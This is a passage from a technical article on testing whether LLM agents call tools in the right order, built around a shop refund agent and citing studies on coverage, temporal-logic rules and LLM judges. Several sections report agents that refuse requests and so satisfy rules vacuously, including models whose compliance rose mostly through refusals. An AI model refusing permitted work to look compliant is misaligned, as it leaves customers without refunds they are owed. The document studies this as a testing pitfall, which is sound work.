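| 30 | about 2.7 × 10³² | 26 | 166 |
| 80 | about 7.2 × 10¹¹⁸ | 42 | 264 |

The reason is that each row covers many selections at once. A row of 15 events contains 455 triples, each in one of its six possible orders. In general, a random row covers any given ordered selection with probability 1/*t*!, so some row must cover at least that share of whatever remains. If *U*₀ is the number of selections at the start, then after *k* well-chosen rows at most

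*U*₀(1 − 1/*t*!)ᵏ

remain. For the 2,730 triples of 15 events this falls below one after 44 rows. The algorithm of Kuhn and colleagues needs only 18. It generates many random rows, keeps the one that covers the most new selections, and adds its reverse, which always covers equally many.

In the system with the peripherals, the team left out the boot step and started from a 12-row array for the other seven steps. Six rows ran the scan before opening the application, so the team swapped the two steps where they were adjacent and replaced the other rows with valid variants. The tests found several errors that no pair of events could explain and that two tests in opposite orders would have missed. The paper doesn't give the number of errors.

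Each test in these arrays uses every event exactly once, so none covers an agent paying the same refund twice. The arrays also leave out arguments and starting states, which testers cover with ordinary covering arrays, where each row is a set of values. For example, three yes-or-no facts about a customer's order have eight combinations, but four tests can cover every combination of any two facts. Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* that the tester must know the relevant factors beforehand, and that coverage is guaranteed only for interactions up to the chosen size. In *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage*, Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker (2025) combine values and order by measuring which combinations of values follow one another across several tests.

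### Getting the model to make the calls

A tester can call the tools directly in the order given by any row of an array but, as with a mock, this doesn't test the model's choice of calls. To test that, the tester has to write a scenario, such as a customer's message and a database record, and see which calls the model makes.

Even a single intended call can be hard to elicit. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) listed the tools each agent may use and the agents it can hand over to in ten multi-agent workflows. For each permitted call or handover, a language model wrote a user message that should cause it without naming the tool or agent. If the trace didn't contain the intended step, the model read the trace and tried again, up to five times.

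The messages produced 45 of the 65 permitted tool calls and 31 of the 41 handovers. (The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, which don't match its results table.) All seven calls in the four simplest workflows succeeded. Many of the misses were two handovers from the start or involved specialists with overlapping jobs. In one case, the assistant was supposed to hand over to a Spanish-speaking agent. Three messages were requests for help in Spanish, and the assistant answered each one itself. The fourth also included the option of being connected to someone else, and the assistant handed over. The experiment was run only once, and a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, both wrote the messages and acted as the agent, so the rates may be quite different for current models.

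It is harder to get a model to make calls in a particular order than to get it to make a single call. A scenario may lead the model to make three calls in the intended order, but the model also chooses the rest of the run. The tester therefore loses the main advantage of a covering array, which is that one test can cover 455 chosen triples.

Full coverage also stops being a sensible goal, because some ordered triples are mistakes and an agent would have to make all of them. When a wrong order never appears, the tester can't tell whether the agent reliably avoids it or the scenarios were too easy. Kahani and Bagherzadeh met this problem when they tried to provoke forbidden tool calls. They succeeded for 23 of 248 agent-tool combinations and caution that failing to provoke a call within five attempts doesn't guarantee safety.

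### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

A scenario that can cause a premature refund may do so only occasionally. If the failure has probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, 299 independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A failure in 2% of runs needs 149, and one in 0.1% needs 2,995. For a small failure rate *p*, the number of runs needed is about 3/*p*.

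If none of the 299 runs fails, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A shop with 10,000 refund requests could still issue almost 100 premature refunds.

Finding out whether a new prompt has made things worse takes many more runs. A formula in Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a report on testing agents for regressions, gives the number of runs for each version:

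*n* = (*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new failure rates, α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, β is the accepted risk of missing the change, and the *z* values come from the normal distribution. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the tester needs about 2,500 runs of each version.

The cost depends heavily on the task. Bhardwaj assumes $5 to $15 for a complex run with a frontier model. At that price, running each of 50 scenarios 299 times would cost between $75,000 and $224,000. His experiments used short tasks, and 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each. At that rate, the same 50 scenarios would cost about $450.

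Testers can do fewer runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping once it is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this cut the average from 100 runs to 22. But every run passed, and detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes roughly 100 runs, so the reduction doesn't apply to a failure that occurs in 1% of runs.

Independence is a strong assumption too. Some providers cache responses to identical requests, so 299 runs may contain far fewer separate choices by the model. A provider may also update the model during the test. Bhardwaj recommends varying the sampling settings, randomising the order of the runs and keeping the test period short.

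The choice of scenarios matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose the agent always pays too early when a customer claims that a colleague has approved the refund, and one customer in a hundred makes this claim. The overall failure rate is 1%, but the tester will never see it in 299 repetitions of an ordinary request. The calculation works only if the tester draws scenarios from the shop's real mix of customers.

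### Coverage measures for agents

Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. Bhardwaj proposes five measures that apply the idea to an agent's behaviour:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | tools used / tools available | Did the agent use every tool at least once? |
| Path | distinct paths seen / estimated number of paths | How many of the possible sequences have occurred? |
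| State | 1 − e^(−s/λ) | How many different situations *s* has the agent been in, relative to a constant λ? |
| Boundary | parameter limits tested / all parameter limits | Have the arguments included extreme values? |
| Model | models tested / models intended for use | Has the tester tried every model that the agent should support? |

The overall score is the fifth root of their product, so a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero.

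Tool coverage doesn't measure order. The run that refunded the out-of-date headphones before checking them can still score 100% if it uses all five tools.

Path coverage does depend on order, since a path is the sequence of actions and tools in a run. The difficulty is the denominator, because nobody knows how many paths are possible. Bhardwaj borrows an estimate that ecologists use for the number of species in an area:

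estimated paths = *d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

where *d* is the number of distinct paths seen, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. Many paths seen only once suggest that others remain unseen.

Suppose that in 100 runs the agent takes one permitted order 55 times and the other 41 times, and that two paths with a repeated lookup occur twice each. Then *d* = 4, *f*₁ = 0 and *f*₂ = 2, so the estimate is four paths and coverage is 100%. But a premature refund that happens in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in any of the 100. If it appears in the next run, the estimate rises to 5.25 and coverage falls to 95%, even though the tests have found the failure they were meant to find.

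Path coverage also does not account for the arguments or results of calls. An agent that checks order 7713 and refunds order 7731 takes the same path as one that checks and refunds a single order. An agent that issues the refund after the check returns "not entitled" also takes that path.

The remaining measures are less closely related to the refund rule. State coverage depends on λ, which the tester has to calibrate. With λ = 50, any 50 situations score 63% and any 150 score 95%. Boundary coverage uses the smallest and largest values a parameter can take. For a purchase date, those may be years away from the day the return period ends, where mistakes are most likely. Model coverage counts a model as tested after any single test.

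Bhardwaj claims that higher coverage correlates with finding more faults, and cites his experiments as support. Those experiments measured differences in tokens, cost and response time between models, but he postpones tests with deliberately introduced regressions to a later version of the paper. The claim may well be true, but there is no direct evidence for it yet.

Ordinary code coverage of the harness is easier to measure, and it is often low. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the harness code that depends on the model's output in ten widely used open-source agents. On average, the developers' tests executed 44% of this code's lines and 41% of its branches. The tests detected 34% of the small artificial faults that the researchers inserted into it. Kimi Code, a coding agent, had the highest line coverage at 93%, but its tests missed 29% of the faults.

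A developer who puts an order rule in the harness should want high coverage of the code that enforces it. Without such a rule, code coverage doesn't measure how many orders of tool calls have been tested, because the same few lines of the loop run every call, and a test with one correct call can execute them all.

### Listing rules instead of sequences

The alternative is to list the order rules and check every run against them. For example, the rule that a successful check must come before a refund applies to runs of any length, so nobody has to write down the sequences it forbids. Fifteen tools make 105 unordered pairs, and a person who knows the business can go through them in an afternoon and ask whether the order matters for each pair.

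The tester still needs suitable scenarios and enough runs. If the customer accepts a repair, the run satisfies the refund rule without testing it, so only runs in which the agent might pay too early test the rule.

The larger problem is that nobody knows whether the list of rules is complete. The shop's list, for example, has no rule against paying a refund twice. Suppose the agent finds the user, fetches the order, gets a positive check, pays the refund twice, and then sends the notice. The run satisfies every rule because each payment comes after a successful check for the same order, but the shop has lost 180 euros. Going through the pairs of tools might not reveal this gap, because the missing rule concerns two calls to the same tool.

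A tester knows the total number of sequences and can report that a suite has covered 60 of 60 ordered triples, but rules have no such total. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) offers a partial substitute, in which a language model writes a safety rule for each case in an existing benchmark. The procedure then repeatedly selects the rule that, when added to the agent's prompt, makes the agent safe in the most remaining cases, and calculates an uncovered rate. This can expose gaps relative to the benchmark, but the rules come from the benchmark's cases, so there is no rule for a danger missing from those cases.

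Two people could also draw up the list separately and compare. If one finds 12 rules, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the simplest estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, one more than the 14 they found together. The estimate assumes that they work independently and that every rule is equally easy to find. If both start from the same written policy, they will probably miss the same rules, and the estimate will be too low.

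## How order is checked on a recorded trace

Software can check a trace for order failures in several ways. The simplest compares the names of the called tools with an expected list, and the most precise applies a logical formula to the calls, their arguments and their results. Two checks can give different answers for the same run, so a reported rate of order failures depends partly on which check the researchers used.

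### Recording the run

Many tools that record agent runs build on OpenTelemetry, a framework for tracing software systems. It stores each operation as a span with a name, a start time, an end time and other attributes. In Kohl and colleagues' test framework, every model call and tool call gets a span, and a test can read a tool call's arguments and result from its span.

OpenTelemetry also uses the word "trace", but in Kohl and colleagues' setup each OpenTelemetry trace covers a single turn, from the user's message to the agent's reply. The attribute `ai.conversation.id` links the turns of a conversation. A test of the refund rule has to join them, because the agent may check entitlement in one turn, ask whether the customer would prefer a voucher, and pay the refund in the next. A test that read only the second turn would wrongly report a missing check.

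Checking a recorded trace doesn't require calling the model or the tools again, so a tester can apply a new rule, such as "no second refund for the same order", to last month's runs with very little computation.

### Comparing the calls with an expected sequence

An exact match requires the agent's calls to be the same as an expected list. An in-order match requires the expected calls to appear in the given order but allows other calls between them.

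Gupta (2026), in *AgentTrustCI*, offers both. AgentTrustCI is a framework for testing Java agents. It checks which tools and parameters the agent used, whether the tool results support its answer, and whether the calls came in an acceptable sequence. The sequence check works like this:

1. Take the names of the called tools, in order.
2. Fail if any of them is on the test case's list of forbidden tools.
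3. Fail if a tool on the "no repeats" list occurs more than once.
4. Pass if the case has no expected sequence.
5. In strict mode, pass only if the two sequences are identical.
6. In relaxed mode, pass if the expected sequence appears in order, whatever else comes between.

In one test case, a user asks for the details of product SKU-42. The agent searches the catalogue, fetches the product and describes it correctly. The expected sequence contains only the fetch, so the run fails in strict mode but would pass in relaxed mode.

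Gupta tried the framework on 55 invented cases, 30 of them with a fault. The three checks together classified all 55 correctly. The sequence check alone found 10 of the faults, because Gupta had written 10 faults for each check. No model took part, so the result shows that the code works as intended on these cases, but not how many of a real agent's mistakes it would find, as Gupta also points out.

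The sequence check uses only tool names, so it can't show whether the agent checked and refunded the same customer order. Gupta notes that it doesn't check data dependencies between calls or support concurrent traces with a partial order.

An in-order match can also pass a run that breaks the refund rule, which requires a check before every refund. Suppose the agent pays a refund, runs the check, and pays again. The first refund came too early, but the match passes because the expected sequence "check, refund" appears later in the run. If the customer accepts a repair instead of a refund, the run follows the rule but fails the match because the expected refund is missing.

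*Trajectory Assertions*, a page in the documentation of the testing tool Agentest, describes four modes for checking tool calls. Two are the exact and the in-order match. The "unordered" mode requires the right set of calls in any order, and the "within" mode accepts any run that uses only listed tools. Unlike AgentTrustCI's sequence check, Agentest also lets the tester specify which arguments each call should have.

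### Forbidden calls and forbidden transitions

A tester can also list calls that the agent must not make. If the customer in a test scenario isn't entitled to a refund, the tester can forbid `issue_refund`. This catches every refund in that scenario, whether it comes before or after the check. It works because the scenario was written so that no refund is due. It can't be used on traces from the live shop, where some refunds are due and nobody has determined in advance which ones.

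A forbidden transition is a rule that one specific call must not directly follow another. For example, the tester could ban `issue_refund` directly after `get_order`, since a check should come between them. But an agent that looks up the order, looks up the customer again and then issues the refund without the check would still pass. To catch this, the rule has to apply no matter how many other calls come between the two.

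### Rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how facts change along a sequence of events. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 for traces that never end. Agent runs end, so the appropriate version is LTL over finite traces (LTLf). *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) credits this version to De Giacomo and Vardi (2013). The two versions share their syntax but can give different results for the same formula. For example, "every event has a next event" is true of every endless trace but false of every finite trace that contains an event.

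These are the main operators, where φ and ψ stand for any statements about an event:

| Symbol | Name | True at an event if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X φ | next | there is a next event, and φ holds there |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later event |
| G φ | always | φ holds now and at every later event |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every event before that |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds until the end of the trace |
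| Y φ | yesterday | there is a previous event, and φ held there |
| O φ | once | φ holds now or held at some earlier event |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ holds now or held earlier, and φ has held at every event after that |

Some systems have only forward-looking operators. Others add backward-looking ones, such as "yesterday" and "once" in *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023). These suit the refund rule well because it concerns what happened before a payment.

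Let refund(*o*) be true of an event that is a call of `issue_refund` for order *o*, and let entitled(*o*) be true of an event in which `check_entitlement` returns "entitled" for *o*. The refund rule is then, for every order *o*:

G( refund(*o*) → O entitled(*o*) )

In words, whenever the agent calls for a refund of an order, a check has already returned "entitled" for that order. The same rule with only forward-looking operators is

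¬refund(*o*) W entitled(*o*)

which means that there is no refund of *o* until a positive check of *o*, and none at all if no such check ever comes.

Ordinary LTL has no variables, so it cannot express "for every order" directly. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a rule language for agent traces, handles this by substitution. Its software collects the relevant values from the trace, here the order numbers, and makes a separate formula for each. A run that involves orders 7713 and 7731 gives two formulas.

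In an ordinary test, the rule takes a few lines of code:

```python
def check_refund_rule(trace):
    entitled = set()
    for event in trace:
        order = event.args.get("order_id")
        if event.tool == "check_entitlement" and event.kind == "result":
            if event.value == "entitled":
                entitled.add(order)
        if event.tool == "issue_refund" and event.kind == "call":
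            assert order in entitled, f"no positive check for {order}"
```

The code relies on each result event carrying the arguments of its call. It reads the trace once and records which orders have passed the check.

A general tool can evaluate any such formula without special code. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) rewrite the formula after each event to state what the rest of the run must satisfy. For the refund rule, the formula ¬refund(*o*) W entitled(*o*) stays unchanged until one of these events occurs. A positive check turns it into "true", and a refund without one turns it into "false". Neither verdict can change afterwards, so a check made after the refund can't reverse the "false" verdict. Their algorithm also reports the steps that led to the verdict, so the developer knows where to look.

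Some rules need arithmetic as well as order, such as the shop's monthly limit of 300 euros per customer. *MENTOR* (2026) expresses the order of calls in temporal logic and the permitted argument values as separate constraints for a solver. Kamath and colleagues also let a rule refer to the current state of the tools, because the trace may not show whether a customer's order can be modified.

### The refund rule on four traces

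These four runs all begin with `find_user` and `get_order`. Orders 7802 and 7713 qualify for a refund, and order 7731 doesn't.

| Run | What the agent does next |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | checks 7802, gets "entitled", refunds 7802 |
| Late check | refunds 7802, checks 7802, gets "entitled" |
| Other order | checks 7713, gets "entitled", refunds 7731 |
| Negative check | checks 7731, gets "not entitled", refunds 7731 |

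The assertions give these results:

| Assertion | Correct | Late check | Other order | Negative check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match of the four tool names | passes | caught | missed | missed |
| In-order match: check, refund | passes | caught | missed | missed |
| No refund directly after `get_order` | passes | caught | missed | missed |
| No refund at all | false alarm | caught | caught | caught |
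| Some check before every refund | passes | caught | missed | missed |
| A check of the same order before every refund | passes | caught | caught | missed |
| A check of the same order that returned "entitled" before every refund | passes | caught | caught | caught |
| Outcome check | passes | missed | caught | caught |

Temporal logic adds nothing here if the rule mentions only tool names. The check improves when the rule also binds the order number, and then the result. In a scripted scenario, the tester knows the order number, 7731, beforehand, so she can get part of this improvement from an in-order match that also requires that argument in both calls.

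The outcome check misses only the run with the late check, the one run that the name-based assertions catch. A team that used both methods would therefore catch all three faulty runs. But if order 7731 had qualified for a refund, the run that checked the wrong order would have passed both.

### Ready-made rules from business processes

Companies had to check the order of recorded steps long before LLM agents existed. Process mining studies business processes through their event logs. One of its main tasks, conformance checking, compares the logged behaviour with the intended process. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) describes conformance checking against a set of rules as testing each trace against each rule. A suite of trace assertions tests an agent's traces in the same way.

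DECLARE is a language for such rules. It supplies templates, so a business analyst can name two activities and let the software produce the formula. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2014) contrasts DECLARE, which permits everything that no rule excludes, with traditional process models, which permit only the sequences they list. DECLARE's approach suits an agent, which may reach a correct result through many different sequences of tool calls.

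Several templates apply to the shop:

| Template | Formula | Meaning for the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precedence | G( refund(*o*) → O entitled(*o*) ) | a positive check before any refund |
| Alternate precedence | G( refund(*o*) → Y( ¬refund(*o*) S entitled(*o*) ) ) | a new positive check before each refund |
| Absence of a second | ¬F( refund(*o*) ∧ X F refund(*o*) ) | at most one refund per order |
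| Response | G( refund(*o*) → F notice(*o*) ) | a notice at some point after every refund |
| Negative succession | G( refund(*o*) → ¬F voucher(*o*) ) | no voucher after a refund |

The formula for alternate precedence follows *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025). It flags an agent that issues two refunds after one check, which the plain refund rule allows. It would still accept a second refund after a second check, so the shop also needs the rule against a second refund, unless the check looks for earlier refunds.

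Going through the templates can also help a tester find forgotten rules. *Comprehensive Process Drift Detection with Visual Analytics* (2019) counts 1,584 possible DECLARE rules for one log of Italian road fines, and process-mining software can measure how well each rule fits a log. Software could do the same with an agent's traces, but somebody who knows the business would need to review the candidate rules, because the traces only show what the agent has usually done, which may include a regular mistake.

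### Harmless runs that an expected sequence rejects

A strict test that requires `find_user` before `get_order` fails when the agent makes these lookups in the other order, which the shop also permits. It also fails when the agent repeats a lookup, which takes a little extra time but does no harm. Developers will probably start to ignore a test that often fails on correct runs.

The "unordered" mode accepts the two lookups in either order, but it also accepts a refund before the check. A better solution is to write one assertion for each rule in the partial order, which still allows either order for the lookups.

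Whether an extra call is harmless sometimes depends on the business. The additional catalogue search in Gupta's test case might be fine at one company but break data-access rules at another. Gupta leaves this decision to the workflow's owner and warns against software that replaces an expected sequence with whatever the agent did last, because that would make a regression the new expected sequence.

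### Rules that hold because nothing happened

An agent that refuses every refund request never breaks the refund rule. Logicians say the rule is vacuously satisfied, because it restricts only runs that contain a refund, and this agent's runs contain none. *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (2023), a paper on predicting the outcomes of business processes, calls the event that makes a rule apply the rule's activation. For the refund rule, the activation is the refund call.

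Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test runs contain a refund and that one of these refunds is premature. The rule holds in 99.9% of all runs but in only 98% of the runs that contain a refund. A prompt that made the agent issue fewer refunds would raise the first percentage without improving the order of its calls.

A tester can avoid the problem by recording whether each trace satisfies, violates or vacuously satisfies the rule, as *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) does. Process miners also use a measure called confidence, which multiplies a rule's success rate by the share of traces that activate it. In the example, confidence would be 98% × 5%, or 4.9%. A low value can mean that agents often break the rule or that they rarely activate it, so reporting the two percentages separately is clearer.

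Elkoussy and Perez observed vacuous satisfaction in an experiment with questions about software repositories. One of their rules required every identifier, file path and number in an answer to appear in some tool result. When they instructed the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. But most of the increase came from refusals, which satisfied the rule because they contained no identifiers to look up.

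A rule can also reject a correct run. In Elkoussy and Perez's language, "Before(check, refund)" is false if either call is missing. That makes sense for a task that requires both calls, but it would report an order failure when a customer accepts a repair instead of a refund. A test suite for the shop therefore needs the refund rule, which allows a missing refund, and some scenarios in which the customer is entitled to a refund and the agent must issue one.

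### Rules about what must happen later

The rule that a notice must follow every refund can't be judged while the run continues. After the refund, the agent hasn't yet sent the notice, but it still may. De Giacomo and colleagues use four verdicts for unfinished runs:

- temporarily true: the run satisfies the rule so far but could still break it;
- temporarily false: the run doesn't satisfy the rule yet but still could;
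- permanently true: nothing that follows can break the rule;
- permanently false: nothing that follows can repair it.

The refund rule starts as temporarily true. It becomes permanently true after a positive check and permanently false after a premature refund. The notice rule switches between temporarily true and temporarily false, and its verdict becomes final only when the run ends. A harness can enforce a rule by blocking a call before it runs only if that call would make the rule permanently false, so it can enforce the refund rule this way but not the notice rule.

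It isn't always clear when a run has ended. If the agent pays, asks the customer whether she needs anything else and plans to send the notice after her reply, a test that treats each turn as a complete run will report a failure. A deadline makes the rule easier to test. Elkoussy and Perez have an operator that requires one call to follow another within a given number of steps. Once those steps have passed without the second call, the run has permanently broken the rule.

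De Giacomo and colleagues also describe rules that apply only after another rule has failed. For example, the shop could require an agent that has paid a refund too early to eventually report it to an employee. Such a rule tests how the agent handles its own mistake.

### Parallel calls

If the model puts `check_entitlement` and `issue_refund` into one response, it writes both calls before it has any result, but many trace formats make the run look correct. AgentLTL, for example, stores each call and its result as one entry with a position. If the check comes first in the list, its entry contains "entitled" and precedes the refund, so the assertion passes.

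OpenTelemetry time stamps only sometimes reveal that a model requested a refund before seeing the result of the check it depended on. If the harness ran the two calls simultaneously, a test can detect that the refund started before the check ended. If the harness ran them one after the other, the check ended before the refund started, as in a correct run. A reliable test therefore also needs a record of which model response each call came from.

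Recording calls and results as separate events solves the problem if the events follow the order in which the model issued the calls and received the results. The trace then has four events: check called, refund called, check returned "entitled", refund returned "paid". The code above would reject this trace. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses such a history, in which a call's result is unavailable until the tool returns it.

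### Checks that have gone stale

The refund rule accepts any earlier positive check, however old. If the agent checks an order twice and gets "entitled" and then "not entitled", the rule still allows the refund. The version below requires that no negative result has come since the last positive one, where rejected(*o*) means that a check returned "not entitled":

G( refund(*o*) → ( ¬rejected(*o*) S entitled(*o*) ) )

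In the code, this takes one more line that removes the order from the set after a negative result.

A change outside the agent's view, such as the cash payment at the local branch, is harder to handle because the trace doesn't record it. A tester can use the time stamps to require that the refund follow within, say, five minutes of the check. A limit on the number of steps would be a mistake, because the agent may make no tool calls while it waits half an hour for the customer's reply. The time limit makes an intervening change less likely but doesn't rule it out. To determine whether the customer was still entitled to the refund when it was paid, the test needs a record of the shop's database at that moment.

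### Code or a language model as the judge

A tester can also give the trace and the written rules to a language model and ask it which rules the run broke. The tester then doesn't have to write formulas, and the method works for rules that are hard to express in code. But a model may give different verdicts on the same trace, and it may get the order of calls wrong in a long trace.

Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches on logs of LLM agents in three simulated environments, where the agents delivered packages by truck, cooked meals in a text game and took a measurement with a thermometer. The agents had to follow rules such as delivering one package before another. Some judging models received the log and the rules in English. Others also received examples of compliance and violation, and a third group also received a correct list of the facts that held at each step.

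In the alternative approach, a language model only labelled each step with the facts that held there, and code then evaluated the formula. Alamdari and colleagues report that small models used this way matched or exceeded frontier models that judged the whole log on their own. In controlled tests, the models' accuracy at temporal reasoning fell markedly as the distance between events and the number of rules and facts grew.

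The comparison somewhat favours the divided method. The correct answers came from the same formula evaluator that the method uses, run on perfect labels, so the method could lose points only through wrong labels. A judging model could also lose points by reading an English rule differently from its formula. Still, the result makes sense, because a program can easily find an earlier event with the same order number, however far back it is.

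For the refund rule, code can assign the labels as well as check the order, because the tool name, the order number and the result are all structured data. The rule that the customer must have agreed to the amount also requires a judgment about whether "fine, go ahead" in the customer's message counts as agreement. A language model can make that judgment, and code can then check that the agreement came before the payment. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their verdicts are correct if the labels are perfect, but a wrong label can produce a wrong verdict.

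Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, apply a similar division more broadly. They write formal conditions for ten kinds of agent failure and let a language model evaluate terms such as whether an action matches the purpose of the previous step. When they instead gave models the trace and asked for a diagnosis, the best one, GPT-5.1, attributed failures with 18.15% accuracy. This figure is not an estimate of a judge's accuracy on order rules, because diagnosis is much harder than answering yes or no about one known rule and GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model.

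Code is weak at checking rules about meaning. Elkoussy and Perez's rule about identifiers checks only that an identifier occurs in a tool result, which doesn't establish that the result supports what the answer says about it. They compared this rule with a language model that judged whether the trace supported every claim in the answer. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the model accepted 6.4%. The two agreed on 77.6% of the traces, but about 75% agreement would be expected by chance because both rejected most answers.

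A judge is also useful for problems that no rule covers, such as a refusal without a good reason. Gupta suggests running it as a separate, advisory step. If it times out, the test should count as unassessed. A person should investigate if its verdict contradicts a rejection by the code.

### Trace assertions in ordinary test suites

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes trace assertions as still uncommon in routine testing, but gives no measured rate. Developers can inspect an agent's calls on platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse, but these are usually separate from the test suites they run with JUnit or PyTest. A developer may therefore notice a premature refund while debugging and never write a test that would catch the next one.

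Kohl and colleagues run their assertions in PyTest whenever somebody changes the agent, and a failed assertion stops the release. In one case study, an agent helps engineers find the cause of cloud failures. A test checks that the agent consults the system's architecture before it reads logs and metrics. The order matters because different services produce similar error messages, so an agent that starts with the logs can form the wrong hypothesis.

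Their published test for a driver-assistance agent is weaker. A customer reports a new phone number, and the test asserts that the agent called `get_customer_information` and that it called `update_customer_information` with the right arguments. These assertions are separate, so as written they would also pass if the update came first. A test on a recorded trace checks the order of calls only if someone writes an assertion for it.

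The framework also lets a tester combine mocked and real model replies in one test. In a test about winter tyres, mocked replies take the agent through the greeting and the diagnosis of the car, and the real model then has to find and book an appointment. For the refund, a tester could script the conversation up to the point where the customer demands her money and leave the next call to the real model. The test would reach that point every time without fixing the order of the tool calls in advance.

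Kohl and colleagues report faster fault diagnosis and less testing effort, but based only on their own impressions. AgentTrustCI has no component that captures traces from a running agent, so a team would have to build one. Trace formats are another obstacle. In January 2026, Kohl and colleagues found only basic conventions for the structure and naming of agent traces. In August, Huo and colleagues described OpenTelemetry conventions that work across frameworks and said that companies had begun to adopt them.

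## Experiments with artificial tools

An agent that calls a shop's tools in the wrong order may have misread the shop's policy or misunderstood what a tool does. Researchers can largely rule out these explanations by giving the agent very simple tools and writing out the whole procedure in the prompt. Elkoussy and Perez did this in July 2026 with a benchmark for AgentLTL, their language for writing rules about traces.

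### A benchmark made of arithmetic

The benchmark has eight tools that do fixed calculations on whole numbers. For example, `tool_c` takes a number *x* and returns 3*x* + 1. The names are neutral so that a model can't infer from them which tool comes first, as it might with `check_entitlement` and `issue_refund`. The tools also keep no state, so the same input gives the same output whatever the agent has called before.

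Each task is a written procedure with loops or branches. One of the twelve templates goes like this:

1. Call the list tool to get some numbers.
2. For each number, call `tool_b` if it is even and `tool_c` if it is odd.
3. Call `tool_d` to add up the results, and report the sum.

In a published example run, the list is 8, 2 and 46. All three numbers are even, `tool_b` returns 11 each time, and the answer is 33.

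Each template has five levels of difficulty, and harder levels have longer lists or more passes through a loop. A correct run takes between 2 and 50 calls. The researchers ran each of seven models six times on every template at every level, which makes 12 × 5 × 6 = 360 runs per model in each of three settings. In the baseline, software only scores the finished trace. In the other two settings, it also blocks calls that break a rule.

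### How the score works

For every task, a program carries out the procedure and records the correct calls. The benchmark derives its rules from this reference trace and sorts them into six layers:

| Layer | What a rule in this layer requires | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Branching | the agent calls the right branch's tool and not the other one | 2 |
| Literal arguments | arguments given in the prompt are correct | 1.5 |
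| Global sequence | the tools in the reference trace appear in its order, possibly with other calls between them | 4 |
| Pair order | one particular call comes before another | 3 |
| Call counts | the agent calls a tool the right number of times | 3 |
| Exact arguments | all arguments are correct, including those computed from earlier results | 1 |

If *G* is the set of rules for a task, *V* the set of rules that the agent broke, and *w* the weight of a rule, the compliance score is

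*C* = 1 − (sum of *w* over *V*) / (sum of *w* over *G*)

The published output for the example run lists six rules, whose weights (in parentheses below) total 17. The agent must call the list tool (2), call `tool_d` (2), call the list tool before `tool_d` (3), make at least three branch calls (3), call `tool_b` at least three times (3), and call `tool_b` before `tool_d` (4). The agent followed all six rules and scored 1.

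Suppose another agent gets the list, guesses the three results, adds them up with `tool_d`, and only then calls `tool_b` three times. It breaks only the last rule, so its score is 1 − 4/17, or about 0.76. That is fairly high for a run that did the central step backwards, so the results for each layer are more informative than the total.

### Results without enforcement

These are the baseline pass rates from July 2026. The last column is the share of runs with the correct final number.

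| Model | Branching | Literal arguments | Global sequence | Pair order | Call counts | Exact arguments | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
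| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Every model does worst on the global sequence layer and second worst on the pair order layer. Every model except DeepSeek-V4-Flash passes at least 83% of the checks in each of the other four layers.

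The comparison between layers is slightly biased against the sequence layer. Its rates all correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 360, which suggests that each run gets a single pass-or-fail sequence check. If so, one misplaced call among thirty fails the check, while one wrong argument may fail only one of many argument checks. Pair order is a better comparison because it also consists of smaller checks. The gap is narrower for pair order, but all seven models still fail more often on order than on branching or arguments.

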